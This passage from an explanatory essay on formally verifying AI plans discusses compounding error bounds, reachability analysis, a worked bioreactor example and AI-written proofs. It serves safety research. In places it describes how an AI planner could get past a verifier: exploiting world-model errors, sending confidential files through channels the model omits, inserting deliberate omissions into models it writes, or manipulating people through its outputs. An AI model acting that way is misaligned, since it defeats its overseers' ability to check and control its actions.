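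Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the risk that the model is wrong. If the probability of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99% if ε is 10⁻⁵, 90% if it is 10⁻⁴, and 37% if it is 10⁻³. This guarantee requires the limit ε to hold at each step given that all earlier steps went as predicted. If it holds only on average over all possible histories, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps at 10⁻³.

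A model that predicts exact values for a physical system is slightly wrong at almost every step, so its ε is close to 1. To make ε small, the model has to predict ranges, and the width of these ranges is the added error e in the recursion w' = Kw + e. Wider ranges reduce ε but make the computed set grow faster. A planner that searches for plans that look good in the model may also favour those where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured on ordinary plans may be too low.

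Many actions on a computer have discrete results, such as a command succeeding or failing. With ten possible results per action, a plan of 1,000 actions has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories. A verifier does not have to examine them all, because many histories lead to the same state. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe everything relevant, there are only about a million states, however long the plan is. If it takes 300 facts, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and the verifier needs a compressed description. That description can lose the relations between facts, just as a box loses the relations between variables.

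With discrete actions, similar states can also lead to very different outcomes. For example, an agent that confuses two folders with similar names may delete the only backup. No useful K describes such a step, so the results for smooth systems are of little use here. The gearbox benchmark is a closer comparison because it is extremely sensitive to the starting position.

Many plans involve other people. Dalrymple and colleagues would describe each person by a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to prove the plan safe for every behaviour in the set, as a reachability tool does with disturbances. The set has to be large enough to include what people really do and small enough for the proof to succeed. On roads, traffic rules provide a workable set. Few other human activities have such clear rules, and other AI agents may have none.

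A commenter with a background in program synthesis asked Ammann how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Another commenter based an answer on a design in her post, in which the AI system can only give a provably unique solution or decline. Each use therefore conveys at most one bit of information. The commenter suggested assuming that no message of fewer than N bits can manipulate a person, and limiting the number of uses to N, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. The horizon matters here too, since 1,000 uses could convey 1,000 bits.

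AI agents also work on much longer tasks than they used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. These hours measure human working time rather than the number of actions the agent took, and the success rate does not show whether the failures were harmless. An agent that took one action per minute for 16 hours would take 960 actions. The longest proof for a learned model covered 80 steps, with three variables, although a step in a driving model is much shorter and simpler than most office actions.

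### What works in the verifier's favour

A verifier does not have to handle every possible plan, as Omohundro argues in a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, but engineers can write programs that are easy to verify. Similarly, an AI system could submit only plans that come with a proof, and look for another plan when it cannot find a proof. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits, including NP-complete problems. Such worst-case results do not rule out proofs for plans chosen because they are simple.

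Choosing designs that are easier to verify does seem to help, at least for controllers, since robust training made the competition's navigation network much faster to verify. It is an extrapolation to say that AI systems could also find verifiable plans for open-ended work. Another commenter under Dickson's post supports software that carries its own proofs but still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

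Feedback can bring K below 1. An agent that checks each result and corrects its mistakes keeps them from accumulating, as a lane-keeping controller does. Dalrymple and colleagues go further in answering the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. They argue that an AI system has to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too.

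An AI system's success does not imply that anyone could have calculated a tight set of outcomes in advance, because the system may succeed through feedback. A driver can cross a city by reacting to traffic without being able to predict it at each junction. A dangerous system could also succeed in 99 attempts out of 100, which would be far too unreliable for a safety proof. Feedback helps the verifier only if the verifier can use the world model to prove that the corrections always work, and some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be corrected.

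Most variables may have no effect on the property being checked. The heat model with a billion variables was manageable partly because the check concerned one temperature. Similarly, if an AI system must not send confidential files outside a company, the verifier may be able to ignore most of what the system does on its own computer. But the heat model's equations show how every variable influences the temperature being checked, while the verifier of an AI system in an office would need some other grounds for leaving something out. Unlike heat, a capable planner might also find a way to send the files through something the model omits.

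Digital environments can have exact rules. A program in a precisely defined language has no unknown physical forces such as friction, and a verifier that tracks its states exactly adds no over-approximation error. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter, describes a prototype that lists the conditions under which each dangerous function call is safe. A language model then has to write the program and prove that it meets these conditions. In a case study on file access, the prototype provably prevented a common weakness that lets programs reach files outside the permitted folder. The prototype needed one attempt and about 3,350 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

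Here a longer program needs more local proofs rather than one enclosure that grows with every action. This is good evidence that proofs can be extended to longer digital plans when the property depends on individual calls. It is weaker evidence that they can rule out harm from many permitted calls combined. The exactness also doesn't extend to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines that run them.

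### A plan with 1,000 actions

Suppose an AI system runs a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow, using a plan of 1,000 actions such as adding nutrients and removing cells. Three quantities must stay within safe limits, and each has a different growth factor.

A thermostat removes 10% of any temperature error between actions, so K = 0.9. Errors in the amount of liquid neither shrink nor grow, so K = 1. The number of cells grows by 10% between actions. The plan removes a fixed number each time to keep the population constant, but any error in the count still grows by 10%, so K = 1.1.

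Suppose a safety proof is possible only if the uncertainty is at most 1. Each quantity starts with an uncertainty of 0.0001, and each action adds another 0.0001.

| Quantity | K | Uncertainty after 100 actions | After 1,000 actions | Last action with a useful bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | no limit |
| Liquid | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 10,000 |
| Cells | 1.1 | 15 | 2.7 × 10³⁸ | 71 |

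The proof for the whole plan fails because of the cells, although the bounds on the other two quantities are still tight at the end. Making all the measurements and actions ten times more precise extends the bound on the cells from 71 actions to 95. To cover all 1,000, the starting uncertainty and the error per action would each have to be about 4 × 10⁻⁴³, which no sensor or pump could achieve. The tank would run out of food or space long before the population reached the bound of 2.7 × 10³⁸. A better model would include these limits, but the population could still exceed the safe level.

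The problem can be solved by a plan in which the AI system counts the cells before each action and removes extra cells equal to a fifth of any excess over the target, or correspondingly fewer cells if there is a shortfall. An error then grows by 10%, but the correction removes 20% of its original size, so K falls to 0.9. If the count is accurate to within 0.0001, counting errors add at most 0.00002 to the error at each action, and the uncertainty settles at 0.0012. The proof then holds for any number of actions, as long as the counter and the pump keep working.

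The new plan has the same length and number of variables as the old one. Whether a long AI plan can be verified therefore depends heavily on how it uses feedback, and is hard to judge from the number of actions alone. The example is much easier to verify than most real plans because each quantity has one known growth factor and none affects the others. Nobody appears to have measured K for the kinds of work AI agents now do, or shown that a single number could describe them.

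### What AI-written proofs could change

Many successful reachability proofs needed expert work that AI systems might take over. For example, CORA's developers and Immler placed surfaces and planes by hand. An AI system could propose thousands of these, along with invariants, coordinates and simplified models.

Nobody would have to trust an AI system that proposed a proof, because a small program can check every step of a proof in a suitable format and reject it if any step is wrong. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) says the checking program is only 300 lines of Python. He reports that success rates in automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write both the program and its proof, they succeeded in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

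These results concern computer programs, not physical plans. In *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, which announces a talk on benchmarks for this work, Lummis (2026) notes that language models' most impressive proofs have been of mathematical theorems. The techniques behind them do not apply directly to verifying software. A proof about a laboratory or a supply chain also needs a world model, and Dickson argues that AI has helped much more with proving than with modelling. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of models and find counterexamples, while people still check the result. If AI systems wrote the models without such checks, a mistake or a deliberate omission could make a dangerous plan provably safe in the model.

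Suppose a verifier had used badly chosen boxes for the bioreactor and calculated a growth factor of 1.1 for the liquid, when the true factor is 1. An AI system that found better coordinates would extend the useful bound from 71 actions to about 10,000. But for the cells under the fixed schedule, the true factor is 1.1. No one could prove that the population stays safe, because for some starting counts within the measured range it does not. The AI system would have to change the plan or obtain better measurements.

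The hardness results also apply to AI-written proofs. An AI system might find a short proof that people had missed, but unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, some true safety claims have no short proof. Plans designed for verification may avoid these cases. In reachability analysis, better representations can remove enormous amounts of excess, as rotating axes did for Moore's square. The field has no comparable result for a long plan in an open environment, so confidence that AI-written proofs will provide one rests on progress in neighbouring fields.
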